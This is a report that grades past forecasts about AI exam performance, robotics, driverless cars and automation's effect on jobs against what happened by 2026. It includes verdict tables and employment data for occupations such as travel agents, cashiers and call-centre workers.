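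LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, has since tested ChatGPT on the exams each year. Inquirer's *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* reports that the model failed the university's papers in 2024. Accounts of the 2025 result conflict. Academic Jobs' *ChatGPT Outperforms Top Students in University of Tokyo and Kyoto University* reports a narrow pass, but Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) quotes a company official saying that ChatGPT was not within range of passing "last year". The official also said that reaching the top score had taken only two years, which fits a failure in 2024 better than one in 2025.

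Nobody disputes that AI could pass the University of Tokyo entrance exam by 2026. ChatGPT scored 503 out of 550 on the science exam and 452 on the humanities exam, while the best human candidates got 453 and 434. Its mathematics score rose from 38 out of 120 to full marks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 496 on the science exam, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores*. LifePrompt sells AI services and had an interest in a good result, but teachers from Kawaijuku, a large exam-preparation chain, marked the written answers. Memorised answers can't explain the scores, because the companies released the models before students sat the exam.

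Scores on the national multiple-choice test rose just as quickly. On the subjects required for one of the university's humanities tracks, ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026).

The Todai program was best at history and poor at English. In 2026 ChatGPT showed almost the reverse pattern, scoring about 90% in English but only about 25% on history questions that required essays, according to Tokyo Weekender. The comparison is loose because the Todai program's history questions were multiple-choice, but it shows that the difficulties of one kind of system are a poor guide to those of the next.

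Tetsunari Inamura, who led the project's work on physical understanding, gave Tainaka's magazine a question that even a program good enough to get into the University of Tokyo would fail to answer. Someone sticks beans to a metal rod with butter and heats one end with a candle. In what order do the beans fall off? He thought answering this took physical experience that nobody could write down as an equation. Today's chatbots answer it easily without any physical experience.

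A general-purpose OpenAI system, not built for Japanese exams, met the goal late, in 2025 or 2026. Miyao has kept working on the problem. In *Evaluating Local LLMs on Japanese National University Entrance Examination Dataset*, Takami, Sekine and Miyao (2025) turned old Center Test questions into a benchmark for language models.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Who made it | Forecaster group | Year made | Deadline | Forecast or goal | Outcome | Verdict |
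|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People commonly talk to their devices | 64% of Pew and Elon's experts | Open forecasting communities | 2008 | 2020 | Forecast | 46% of US adults used a voice assistant in 2017 | Correct |
| Most search queries are spoken | Peter Norvig, Google | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | About 20% of US mobile searches in 2016; people still mostly type in 2026 | Wrong |
| An experimental minority of queries come from brain signals | Peter Norvig, Google | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | No minimum size stated | Unscorable |
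| Search returns a synthesis, not just a list | Peter Norvig, Google | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | Short factual answers in 2020; chatbots and AI summaries from 2022 to 2024 | Late |
| Search translates foreign documents automatically | Peter Norvig, Google | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | One-click translation of pages the user had found | Partly correct |
| Search judges pages by whether their premises fit reality | Peter Norvig, Google | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | Google's ranking formula is secret | Unscorable |
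| People always carry phone-like devices that are far more capable | Matt Cutts, Google | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | They did | Correct |
| Much personal information is in the cloud | Matt Cutts, Google | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | It was | Correct |
| Personal data makes results much more relevant | Matt Cutts, Google | Firms | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast | Location mattered, past clicks mostly didn't | Partly correct |
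| A program passes the University of Tokyo entrance exam | National Institute of Informatics | Academic researchers | 2011 | 2021 | Goal | Project gave up in 2016; ChatGPT beat the top human score in 2026 | Late |
| Semantic web falls short and average users notice little | 47% of Pew and Elon's respondents | Open forecasting communities | 2010 | 2020 | Forecast of no change (not tallied) | Tags on 44.3% of websites, with little visible effect | Correct |
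| Keyword search soon looks as dated as vinyl records | Oren Etzioni | Academic researchers | 2011 | "Soon" | Forecast (comparison) | No date to score against | Unscorable |
| A program gets a high score on the National Center Test | National Institute of Informatics | Academic researchers | 2011 | 2016 | Goal (comparison) | Deviation score of 57.1 on a mock exam, above average | Partly correct |

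## Did robots and driverless cars arrive on schedule?

The robots that arrived on time were mostly ones that move around without handling much, such as warehouse carts, drones and vacuum cleaners. Robots that pick things up progressed more slowly, as did driverless cars on public roads.

### The roadmap for American robotics

In 2006 a group of senior American roboticists asked the Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists plan research, to support a national robotics plan. Henrik Christensen of the Georgia Institute of Technology led the work. Christensen (2009), in *A National Roadmap for Robotics*, says that more than 140 people from industry, national laboratories and universities took part in four workshops in the summer of 2008. They presented the roadmap to members of Congress in May 2009.

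*A Roadmap for US Robotics* was partly a request for money. Christensen complained that government robotics programmes were scattered across agencies, and in 2011 the government responded with a joint National Robotics Initiative. CRA's announcement of the roadmap predicted that over "the next decade or two" robotics would affect daily life at least as much as the internet had.

The 2009 prediction was for 2029, so it is not yet due, but the expected date has kept moving. In *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013), the same community expected robots to become as common as computers "over the next decades". In *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024), published fifteen years after the first edition, it expected this within the next decade.

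The roadmap also set targets for five, ten and 15 years ahead (IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine, 2012). *Next Generation Robotics*, a review that robotics researchers wrote around 2016, calls the roadmaps "a metric by which to measure progress", so it is fair to score them. The targets count as goals because they were conditional on enough research funding. The dated targets below come from the 2013 edition, so they are included only for comparison and left out of the tally.

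NIST's *Robotic Hand Technologies and Performance Benchmarking* quotes two of the predictions, both about robot hands for factories. The first was that by 2018, simple hands with few independent joints would be able to grip objects robustly. The second was that by 2023, hands with ten or more joints would also be able to grasp objects, and to manipulate them to a limited extent.

Researchers met the second goal first, though it sounds harder. In 2018 OpenAI trained a human-like robot hand with 24 joints to turn a block to any position the researchers asked for. A year later the same kind of hand turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. It finished about 60% of its attempts, and 20% after the hardest scrambles, which is enough for "limited" manipulation.

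The first goal was harder because it required a robust gripper, one that succeeds on almost any object, almost every time. In 2016 Christensen said that the most advanced robots had the grasping abilities of a one-year-old, according to I-Connect007's *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap Calls for Regulation, Research and Education*. The 2020 edition of *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (Christensen, Amato and colleagues, 2021) still described the lack of flexible grippers as a major limitation and called for research to bring robots closer to the dexterity of a young child. By 2018 some warehouse robots could reliably pick up goods of a suitable shape, so the goal was partly met.

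SurgRob's *US updates its Robotics Roadmap* (2013) quotes a five-year goal for surgical robots to provide the full suite of physical feedback. The blog also complained that the roadmap gave no references for its claims. Surgeons using da Vinci, the leading robot, move the instruments remotely from a console, and in 2013 they had to judge by eye how hard they were pulling. A rival system, Senhance, offered some force feedback from 2017, and da Vinci followed in 2024. Neither gives surgeons close to a full sense of touch, so this goal was also partly met.

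The 2013 authors were more cautious about homes. According to myForesight, they thought service robots with general autonomy were likely 10 to 15 years away, or between 2023 and 2028. In 2020 Christensen and colleagues found that the home robots selling in large numbers were still vacuum and floor cleaners, and that the companion robots just coming onto the market could do only a few tasks.

### Where robots did spread

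The roadmap was right about warehouses. In 2009 it identified a large opportunity in logistics, because companies had considered automating less than 15% of the distribution process (summarised in Kellett (2009), *Roadmap to the Future*). Amazon bought Kiva Systems, then the leading maker of warehouse robots, for $775 million in 2012. Kiva's typical installation had 500 robots and its largest had 1,000, according to Robohub's *Capitol Hill event welcomes revised robotics roadmap* (2013). Amazon was using more than 200,000 robots by 2020 and passed a million in 2025.

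Kiva succeeded by avoiding the hardest problem, which is grasping items. Its robots slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a person, who picks out the item. The robots drive on a floor closed to people and find their way by reading markers stuck to the ground.

The authors had expected robots to move beyond mass production and into small firms making short runs of customised goods, but factories changed less than they had hoped. Rodney Brooks's company, Rethink Robotics, built a two-armed robot called Baxter for this market, and Brooks told Congress in 2013 that one had been doing useful work at a plastics factory a day after delivery. The company closed in 2018. Other firms sold "collaborative" robots that can work beside people without a fence. Christensen and colleagues reported that the American market for industrial robots was growing by more than 10% a year and put its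 penetration at under 10%.

Much assembly work is still manual. University of Colorado's *The Future of Robotic Assembly* (2024) gives BMW's engine assembly as an example, and Moore's *Robotics Developers Target High-Variability Assembly as Automation Expands* (2026) reports that jobs needing dexterity and adaptability have remained hard to automate. According to the 2024 roadmap, the United States fell from fourth to tenth in industrial robot use between 2009 and 2024, its government had ended the National Robotics Initiative, and China was buying 52% of all robots sold.

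### What the intelligence analysts expected

*Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), a report commissioned by the US National Intelligence Council, covers six technologies that might change the balance of power by 2025. One of them is service robotics, meaning robots that work outside factories. The report describes four possible futures for these robots, depending on how fast the technology improved and how much governments and companies spent on it.

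In the most optimistic scenario, "Autonomous World", even a simple leisure robot can help with tidying up and home security by 2020, and autonomous vehicles are common. This was one of four possibilities, so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast. The real 2020 looked more like "Quasi-Autonomy", in which AI improves steadily without a breakthrough for robots, simple home robots sell well, and most new vehicles assist their drivers. A detail from the gloomiest scenario, "Niche Products", was also close to later events. In it, Chinese competition forces iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, to sell its home robot business in 2015. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer.

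The analysts also made claims outside the scenarios, with deadlines of 2015 or 2025. One was that the market for non-industrial robots could reach $15 billion by 2015. The International Federation of Robotics put that year's sales at about $6.8 billion, and sales did not pass $15 billion until about 2019.

They did better on drones. They expected simple, widely available robots to make terrorist use of unmanned systems possible by 2025, and Islamic State was dropping grenades from modified hobby drones in Iraq by 2016. They also expected military unmanned systems to become much more autonomous by 2025. In Ukraine, both sides now use drones that can keep following a target after losing contact with the pilot. Flying is relatively easy for a robot because the sky has few obstacles and it does not have to handle anything.

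Ground vehicles were much harder. In 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. This goal was one reason DARPA held its desert races. In 2015 the army had many small remote-controlled robots for bomb disposal, but no unmanned fighting vehicles in regular service.

The council's analysts also thought that by 2025 robots could be working alongside people who look after the elderly, particularly in Japan and South Korea. In a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, only about 10% had introduced any kind of care robot.

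*Global Trends 2025*, the council's main report, came out in November 2008 and went further. According to Computerworld, it predicted that by 2025 robots would be advanced enough to take over low-skilled jobs. The council said the report was not "an exercise in prediction" (Small Wars Journal, *Global Trends 2025*, 2008), but a reader would have taken a statement about 2025 as a forecast. Robots can now carry goods across a warehouse and clean a supermarket floor, but they still can't do most of what a hotel cleaner or kitchen porter does, so the prediction was partly correct.

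### A robot in every home

In 2006 South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication wanted to put a robot in every home. Some reports from the time give the target date as 2020 and others as 2013, but the country did not reach the goal by either date. Robot vacuum cleaners became common there, but most households did not have one in 2020.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared computers with animal brains by estimating how many instructions per second each could carry out. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he predicted all-purpose robots with the brainpower of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. He repeated this sequence in *Scientific American* in 2009. He expected the mouse-like robots to have computers capable of 100 billion instructions per second and to learn from their own successes and failures.

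High-end desktop processors reached this speed around 2010, earlier than Moravec predicted, but even by 2026 nobody was selling large numbers of all-purpose robots that learn on the job. Moravec wrongly assumed that software would follow quickly once the hardware was fast enough. This is surprising because he had explained the difficulty himself in 1988, when he observed that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Christensen made almost the same comparison in 2016.

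### Why grasping is hard

Most robots hold an object by squeezing it between two fingers, and friction keeps it from falling. If each finger presses with force N, the fingers can support a weight of up to 2μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction (a measure of how well the surfaces grip). A one-kilogram bottle weighs about 9.8 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 9.8 newtons. If the bottle is wet and μ falls to 0.1, each finger needs 49 newtons, which would crush many other things in a kitchen. A robot can't see μ, so it has to guess or feel for slipping, and most robot grippers have little sense of touch.

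A long object can rotate even in a firm grip. If the fingers hold it away from its balance point, gravity turns it around the line between the two fingertips, like a seesaw on its pivot, and small fingertips resist this twisting badly. It Can Think's *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* lists long, thin objects, door handles and turning an object within the hand among the things that two-finger grippers struggle with. People turn a pen within the hand when they pick it up to write, but a two-finger gripper usually has to put the pen down and pick it up again.

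More fingers would help, but every extra joint needs a motor or cable, and a hand has little room for them. Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan told Smithsonian Magazine that this makes human-like hands delicate and expensive, and that industry rarely uses them. More fingers also make it harder for a camera to see the object, because the hand covers it just as the robot makes contact. According to Billard (2019), researchers had to develop better perception to deal with this.

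### Why homes are harder than factories

A factory engineer can remove most of these problems in advance, because the same part arrives in the same position every few seconds and the engineer chooses the grip, force and lighting. Nobody can do this in a home, where mugs differ, the lighting changes and a child may have left a toy on the floor.

Small failure rates also add up over a long job. Suppose a robot loading 40 items into a dishwasher handles each one correctly 99% of the time. It would finish without a mistake about 67% of the time (0.99^40), so about one load in three would end with something dropped, broken or left out. To get through 99% of loads without a mistake, the robot would have to handle each item correctly about 99.97% of the time.

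Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* found the same weakness in the robots of 2026. They became less reliable as tasks got longer and surroundings more varied, and few demonstrations showed a robot coping with new objects and places without extensive retraining. They were also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Epoch AI considers this less important because a robot can work 20 hours a day, or do the housework while its owner is out.

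Machine learning has made robots much more adaptable since 2010, but they need examples to learn from. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) expects the speed of future progress to depend partly on the supply of high-quality training data. No collection of recorded robot movements is comparable to the text on the internet, and creating one requires running real robots or building realistic simulations.

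### Driverless cars

In 1960, engineers tested a modified Citroën that could drive itself at up to 130 km/h by sensing a magnetic field under the road, according to Zenzic. DARPA's races later suggested that cars might soon drive themselves without special roads.

In January 2008, two months after the Urban Challenge, General Motors' head of research, Larry Burns, said the company planned to test driverless technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018. Owners would use the driverless mode on highways and take over on local streets. In 2017 GM began selling Super Cruise, which steers, accelerates and brakes on mapped highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but a camera checks that they are watching the road. GM has since promised a system for 2028 that lets them look away. The company missed its 2008 goal, even for highway driving.

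GM was more careful by October 2011, when it said self-driving vehicles could be ready by the end of the decade. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. His deadline was 2017, slightly too early to be included in the tally.

In April 2017 Waymo, formerly Google's car project, invited families around Phoenix, Arizona, to use its cars as a free taxi service, with an employee at the wheel in case of trouble. Brin was therefore partly correct. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs, where it had about 300 cars. Before the opening it had been giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and only 5% to 10% of those had been fully driverless.

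GM's 2011 statement also counts as partly correct, since by 2020 the technology was ready for one suburban area with dry weather and wide roads. The experts who thought in 2010 that autonomous cars were at least eight years from the streets were more accurate than either company, but the tally leaves them out because the news report did not name them. Expectations elsewhere had fallen by 2019. Zenzic, a body the British government helped set up, reported that Waymo and leading carmakers were playing down the idea that a driverless age was imminent, while Tesla's Elon Musk still predicted it by 2020. Zenzic itself planned for significant numbers of self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2030.

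Driverless taxi services grew quickly once they worked. By early 2026 Waymo had about 3,000 cars and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, at least 200 times as many as in early 2020. In China, Baidu's driverless taxis were giving about 250,000 rides a week by October 2025. A 2010 prediction of widespread driverless taxis in 2025 would have been about right.

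### Rare events on the road

Google's cars could already do most normal driving in 2010. The main obstacle was matching how long people drive between serious mistakes, which requires a car to handle situations that a test driver may never meet. Christensen said in 2016 that American drivers cover about 100 million miles for each fatal accident, and that matching this is "far from trivial" (Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016)).

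It is also hard to prove that a car is as safe as a human driver. If it is exactly as safe, the chance that it covers m million miles without a fatal accident is e^(−m/100), which falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as people. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. Google had driven 140,000 miles when it revealed its project.

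Less severe crashes are more common, so they give useful evidence sooner. Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. The company reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how self-driving software can fail in a rare situation. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she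 would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The employee at the wheel was looking at a phone.

Rare events could also affect many cars at once, causing problems that could not appear in a test with a few cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent a confirmation request to remote staff. Staff could not keep up with the number of simultaneous requests, and stationary cars blocked the streets.

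One bad accident can also end a programme. GM's driverless taxi company, Cruise, opened its service to the public in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service.

### Verdicts

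Only the first two rows enter the tally.

| Claim | Who made it | Forecaster group | Year made | Deadline | Forecast or goal | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM has cars on the road that drive themselves on highways | Larry Burns, General Motors | Firms | 2008 | 2018 | Goal | Drivers of GM cars must still watch the road in 2026 | Wrong |
| Self-driving vehicles are ready | General Motors | Firms | 2011 | 2020 | Forecast | Driverless taxis in one part of Arizona; no driverless cars on sale | Partly correct |
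| Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | Sergey Brin, Google | Firms | 2012 | 2017 | Forecast (comparison) | Trial for Phoenix families, with an employee at the wheel | Partly correct |
| Simple robot hands grasp robustly | US robotics roadmap | Academic researchers | 2013 | 2018 | Goal (comparison) | Reliable only for suitable objects | Partly correct |
| Hands with ten or more joints have limited dexterity | US robotics roadmap | Academic researchers | 2013 | 2023 | Goal (comparison) | Laboratory hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube in 2019 | Correct |
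| Surgical robots give full physical feedback | US robotics roadmap | Academic researchers | 2013 | 2018 | Goal (comparison) | Some force feedback from 2017 | Partly correct |
| Non-industrial robot market reaches $15 billion | National Intelligence Council | Government bodies | 2008 | 2015 | Forecast (comparison) | $6.8 billion (2.2, predicted larger); passed $15 billion about 2019 | Late |
| Terrorists can use simple unmanned systems | National Intelligence Council | Government bodies | 2008 | 2025 | Forecast (comparison) | Islamic State used armed hobby drones by 2016 | Correct |
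| Military unmanned systems are much more autonomous | National Intelligence Council | Government bodies | 2008 | 2025 | Forecast (comparison) | Drones in Ukraine follow targets without a pilot | Correct |
| Robots help to look after the elderly | National Intelligence Council | Government bodies | 2008 | 2025 | Forecast (comparison) | In about 10% of Japanese care institutions in 2019 | Partly correct |
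| Robots are able to take over low-skilled jobs | National Intelligence Council | Government bodies | 2008 | 2025 | Forecast (comparison) | Able to do some, mainly moving goods and cleaning floors | Partly correct |
| A third of ground combat vehicles are unmanned | US Congress | Government bodies | 2000 | 2015 | Goal (comparison) | None in regular service | Wrong |
| A robot in every South Korean home | Ministry of Information and Communication | Government bodies | 2006 | 2020 (2013 in some reports) | Goal (comparison) | Most homes had none | Wrong |
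| All-purpose robots learn as well as a mouse | Hans Moravec | Academic researchers | 1999 | 2020 | Forecast (comparison) | Fast enough computers by about 2010, but no such robots on mass sale | Wrong |

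## Did automation replace the workers it was expected to replace?

Most office and shop workers still had their jobs in 2019, and the best evidence that AI is replacing some of them dates from after 2023. A forecaster in 2010 had good reason to expect software to take over office and shop work before robots took over cleaning or cooking, because software does not have to handle physical objects.

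### Gartner's 85%

In a brochure for one of its 2011 conferences, Gartner predicted that by 2020 customers would manage 85% of their relationship with a company without interacting with a human. This became one of the most widely repeated forecasts about service work, but it came from an advertisement rather than a research report, and readers had no way to check the number.

The Mighty Copywriter's May 2011 blog post *In the Year 2020* stated that corporate buyers would manage 85% of their supplier relationships without a salesperson. Those buyers may still deal with other people, such as billing staff. Companies selling chatbots later changed this to the much stronger claim that 85% of customer interactions would take place without a human.

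One of these versions can be true while another is false. Suppose a bank customer checks her balance on her phone 17 times in a month and calls the bank three times about a disputed payment. She has handled 85% of her contacts without a human, but she still needed one for the only problem she had.

Gartner (2019) reported that only 9% of customers solved their issues completely through self-service. This figure is not directly comparable with the 85% forecast because it covers only customers with a problem, leaving out everyone who ordered, paid or tracked a parcel online without trouble. Customers who did most of the work on a website but phoned at the end also count among the other 91%.

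The forecast therefore can't be scored. Many people who banked and shopped online were probably already near 85% in 2011 if every website visit counts, but the forecast was badly wrong if only solving problems counts. Companies had a reason to encourage self-service, since in 2019 a contact by phone, live chat or email cost them $8.01 on average and a self-service contact about $0.10. But Gartner found that live calls were not decreasing, and that customers who tried several channels often ended up phoning.

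Gartner has since become more careful. Gartner (2015) predicted that a third of customer service interactions would still need a human in 2017, which can at least be measured. Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028, and that half of the organisations expecting AI to shrink their service staff significantly would drop those plans by 2027. The 2028 forecast is very safe, because it would be wrong only if one of those companies had no human agents left.

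### How the US government projects jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for about 750 occupations. People use them to choose careers and plan training courses, so an error can lead to poor decisions.

Lockard and Wolf (2012) explain the method in *Occupational employment projections to 2020*. The bureau projects the population and the labour force, then the size of the economy, then each industry's output and the number of workers it will need. Finally, it divides each industry's workers among occupations, reducing an occupation's share if it expects machines to take over some of that occupation's tasks.

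For example, the bureau expected the postal service to lose 27.7% of its jobs between 2010 and 2020. If every occupation had kept its share of postal jobs, the number of mail sorters would also have fallen by 27.7%. But sorting machines were improving, so the bureau projected a 48.5% fall for sorters, which cuts their share by about 29% (0.515 ÷ 0.723 = 0.71). It projected a fall of only 12.0% for mail carriers, because people still had to deliver the letters.

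The method also assumes full employment in the final year and ignores booms and recessions. That assumption caused a large error in the 2008–18 projections. Lacey and Wright (2009) projected in *Occupational employment projections to 2018* that employment would grow by 10.1%, from 150.9 million jobs to 166.2 million. In its own evaluation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put actual growth at 6.7% and blamed the unusually slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession.

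The bureau was right 78% of the time about whether an occupation would grow or shrink. But most occupations grow in most decades, so a forecaster who always guessed growth would usually be right too. On the harder question of which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, the bureau was right 52% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

The bureau also compared its projections with a naive model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. Across all occupations, the gaps between projected and actual shares added up to 14.7 percentage points for the bureau and 15.8 for the naive model. Half of each sum is the share of workers that forecast put in the wrong occupation, about 7.4% and 7.9%. The bureau was closer for 413 occupations and the naive model for 324. So the staff's research on automation, outsourcing and changing products improved the forecast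 only slightly. The bureau's separate projections of the labour force were also slightly better than a naive model, with an average error of 6.4% against 7.3%.

The next round of projections was closer on total employment. Lockard and Wolf projected growth from 143.1 million jobs in 2010 to 163.5 million in 2020. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 162.8 million. Later projections were too low. Employment grew 13.2% over 2012–22, against a projected 10.8%, and 12.9% over 2014–24, against a projected 6.5%, according to the bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for each period. If automation had been destroying jobs faster than the bureau allowed for, these later projections would have been too high.

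### Six occupations

Employment in an occupation rarely doubles or halves in ten years, so nearly every projection would pass the test this report used for chips and data. This section therefore applies the same error factors to the percentage change in jobs rather than to the number of jobs. A projection also counts as correct if it came within 2% of the actual number of jobs, and as wrong if the number moved clearly in the other direction or did not move.

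Lacey and Wright expected the number of travel agents to barely change, from 105,300 in 2008 to 104,100 in 2018. By 2010 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 82,800, and its handbook entry, *Travel Agents*, forecast 10% growth by 2020. Instead, there were 81,700 in 2016, according to CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for Travel Agents*. By then the bureau was forecasting a 12% drop by 2024 because it expected people to keep using the internet to research and book their own trips, according to Travel Weekly's *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024*. People had been booking flights online since the 1990s. The newest edition of the bureau's *Travel Agents* counts 61,500 in 2025.

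**Medical transcriptionists** type up doctors' dictated notes, an obvious job for speech recognition. The bureau expected their number to grow from 105,200 in 2008 to 116,900 in 2018, partly because an ageing population would need more medical care. By 2018 there were fewer than 60,000, making this the bureau's worst forecast of the six. Speech recognition was one cause, and doctors were also typing more notes directly into electronic records.

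**Cashiers.** Supermarkets installed many self-checkout machines in the 2010s, but the number of cashiers hardly changed. The bureau projected about 3.7 million cashiers for 2018 and 3.6 million for 2020, and the actual number was about 3.6 million in both 2018 and 2019.

The bureau projected that the number of translators and interpreters would grow 22% from 2008 to 2018 and 42% from 2010 to 2020. The number rose from 50,900 in 2008 to about 76,000 in 2018, an increase of about 49%, so the first projection was too low even though free translation software had improved greatly. The software mostly translated things nobody would have paid a person to translate, while hospitals and courts still needed interpreters who could be held responsible for mistakes.

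**Customer service representatives.** The bureau expected their number to grow from 2.25 million in 2008 to 2.65 million in 2018, but it reached almost 3 million. American companies added about 700,000 of these jobs during a period when customers were expected to stop dealing with humans.

**Physicians.** The bureau projected that the number of physicians and surgeons would grow by 22%, from 661,400 to 805,500 in 2018. It grew by 14%, to about 757,000, but automation was not the reason for the shortfall.

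Travel agents and transcriptionists lost jobs because software let travellers book their own flights and doctors produce their own notes. Cashiers and service staff kept the parts of their jobs that customers could not or would not do themselves. This is easy to see in hindsight, but a forecaster in 2009 could have asked of each occupation whether software would let someone else do the whole task.

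### The authors who expected much more

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, made the most sweeping argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). Economists usually reply to fears about automation that machines make goods cheaper, so people spend the savings on other things, and the firms that make those things hire the displaced workers. Ford thought this had worked only because machines were tools that an average worker could learn to use. Once machines could do what the average worker does, he argued, they could do the new jobs too. Because workers are also customers, businesses would lose sales as workers lost wages, and even the owners of the machines would become poorer.

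Ford also argued that a radiologist's job could be easier to automate than a housekeeper's, because reading a scan needs only software, while cleaning a room needs a robot that can see and handle objects well. The slow progress of household robots supports his view that housekeeping is hard to automate.

In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued that computers were improving faster than people and companies could adapt, and that this helped explain why so few Americans had found work since the recession. They did not expect work to end.

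*Race Against the Machine* used the story of an inventor who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, and so on. The amounts are manageable for the first half of the board and become impossibly large in the second. The book counted from 1958, when US statisticians began to track investment in information technology, and assumed that computing power doubled every 18 months. On that basis, computers completed 32 doublings and entered the second half of the board in 2006, so the book treated recent surprises such as Google's self-driving car as only the beginning. The calculation is about computing power and does not directly estimate how many people a faster computer replaces.

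In a January 2012 essay for TechCrunch, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested in health technology, wrote that he expected software eventually to make the average doctor unnecessary. He thought the best 10% or 20% of doctors would still be needed to help improve the software for at least two decades.

The tally leaves out all three arguments because none gives a date for the job losses. Ford wrote that the change might be many years or decades away. Khosla expected the best doctors to be needed for two decades, which runs to 2032, but did not say when the others would no longer be needed.

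### What happened by 2019

US unemployment was about 9% when Brynjolfsson and McAfee published in 2011. By the end of 2019 it was 3.5%, the lowest in about fifty years. Computers kept improving throughout, so if they had been an important reason for weak hiring then, hiring should have stayed weak. The slow recovery from the financial crisis is a better explanation.

This result is weaker evidence against Ford, because his argument depends on machines that can do what an average worker does, and no such machines existed in 2019. It does count against reading his book as a description of the coming decade.

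### Call centres after ChatGPT

Call centres are a good place to look for the effects of large language models, because the work is mostly conversation and companies record it. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent showed the steepest fall.

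The timing alone would prove little, since online shopping had boomed during the pandemic and some decline was likely afterwards. Revelio's comparison with other office jobs is more persuasive. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative work, so a general slump would have affected both. After ChatGPT's release, call centre employment stalled or shrank while other white-collar employment kept growing.

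Most workers who leave have not moved to better-paid jobs. Of those who changed jobs in these countries, only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Revelio's global count is a better guide than figures for individual countries, because companies often move this work from one country to another. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes much more than call centres, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. In Jamaica, outsourcing jobs fell by a third in two years to about 40,000, but an industry leader quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026) blamed low productivity,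 a hurricane and a shortage of workers.

AI may even help some countries win more of the work. Fortune (2026) cites research finding that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. It also cites the economist Emma Harrington, who suggests that AI is now making it easier to trade labour across languages. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home while Philippine employment grew.

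The argument for optimism is that cheaper service leads people to use more of it. If AI cuts the human time needed per enquiry by 30%, the number of enquiries has to rise by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43) to keep everyone employed, which is plausible over several years. If it cuts the time by 80%, enquiries have to rise fivefold, which is hard to imagine because people don't want to contact their phone company five times as often. Customers may slow the change, since 87% of the 3,566 people surveyed by Gartner (2026) called access to a human essential, but a company can provide that access with far fewer humans than it employs today.

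### Were they early or wrong?

The argument that these authors were right but early rests on events since late 2022. Chatbots can now do much of the work in many office jobs, and call centres began to shrink about a year after ChatGPT appeared. American employment of customer service representatives fell from 2.98 million in 2022 to about 2.8 million in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projects further decline. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers. These occupations are mostly desk jobs, as Ford expected.

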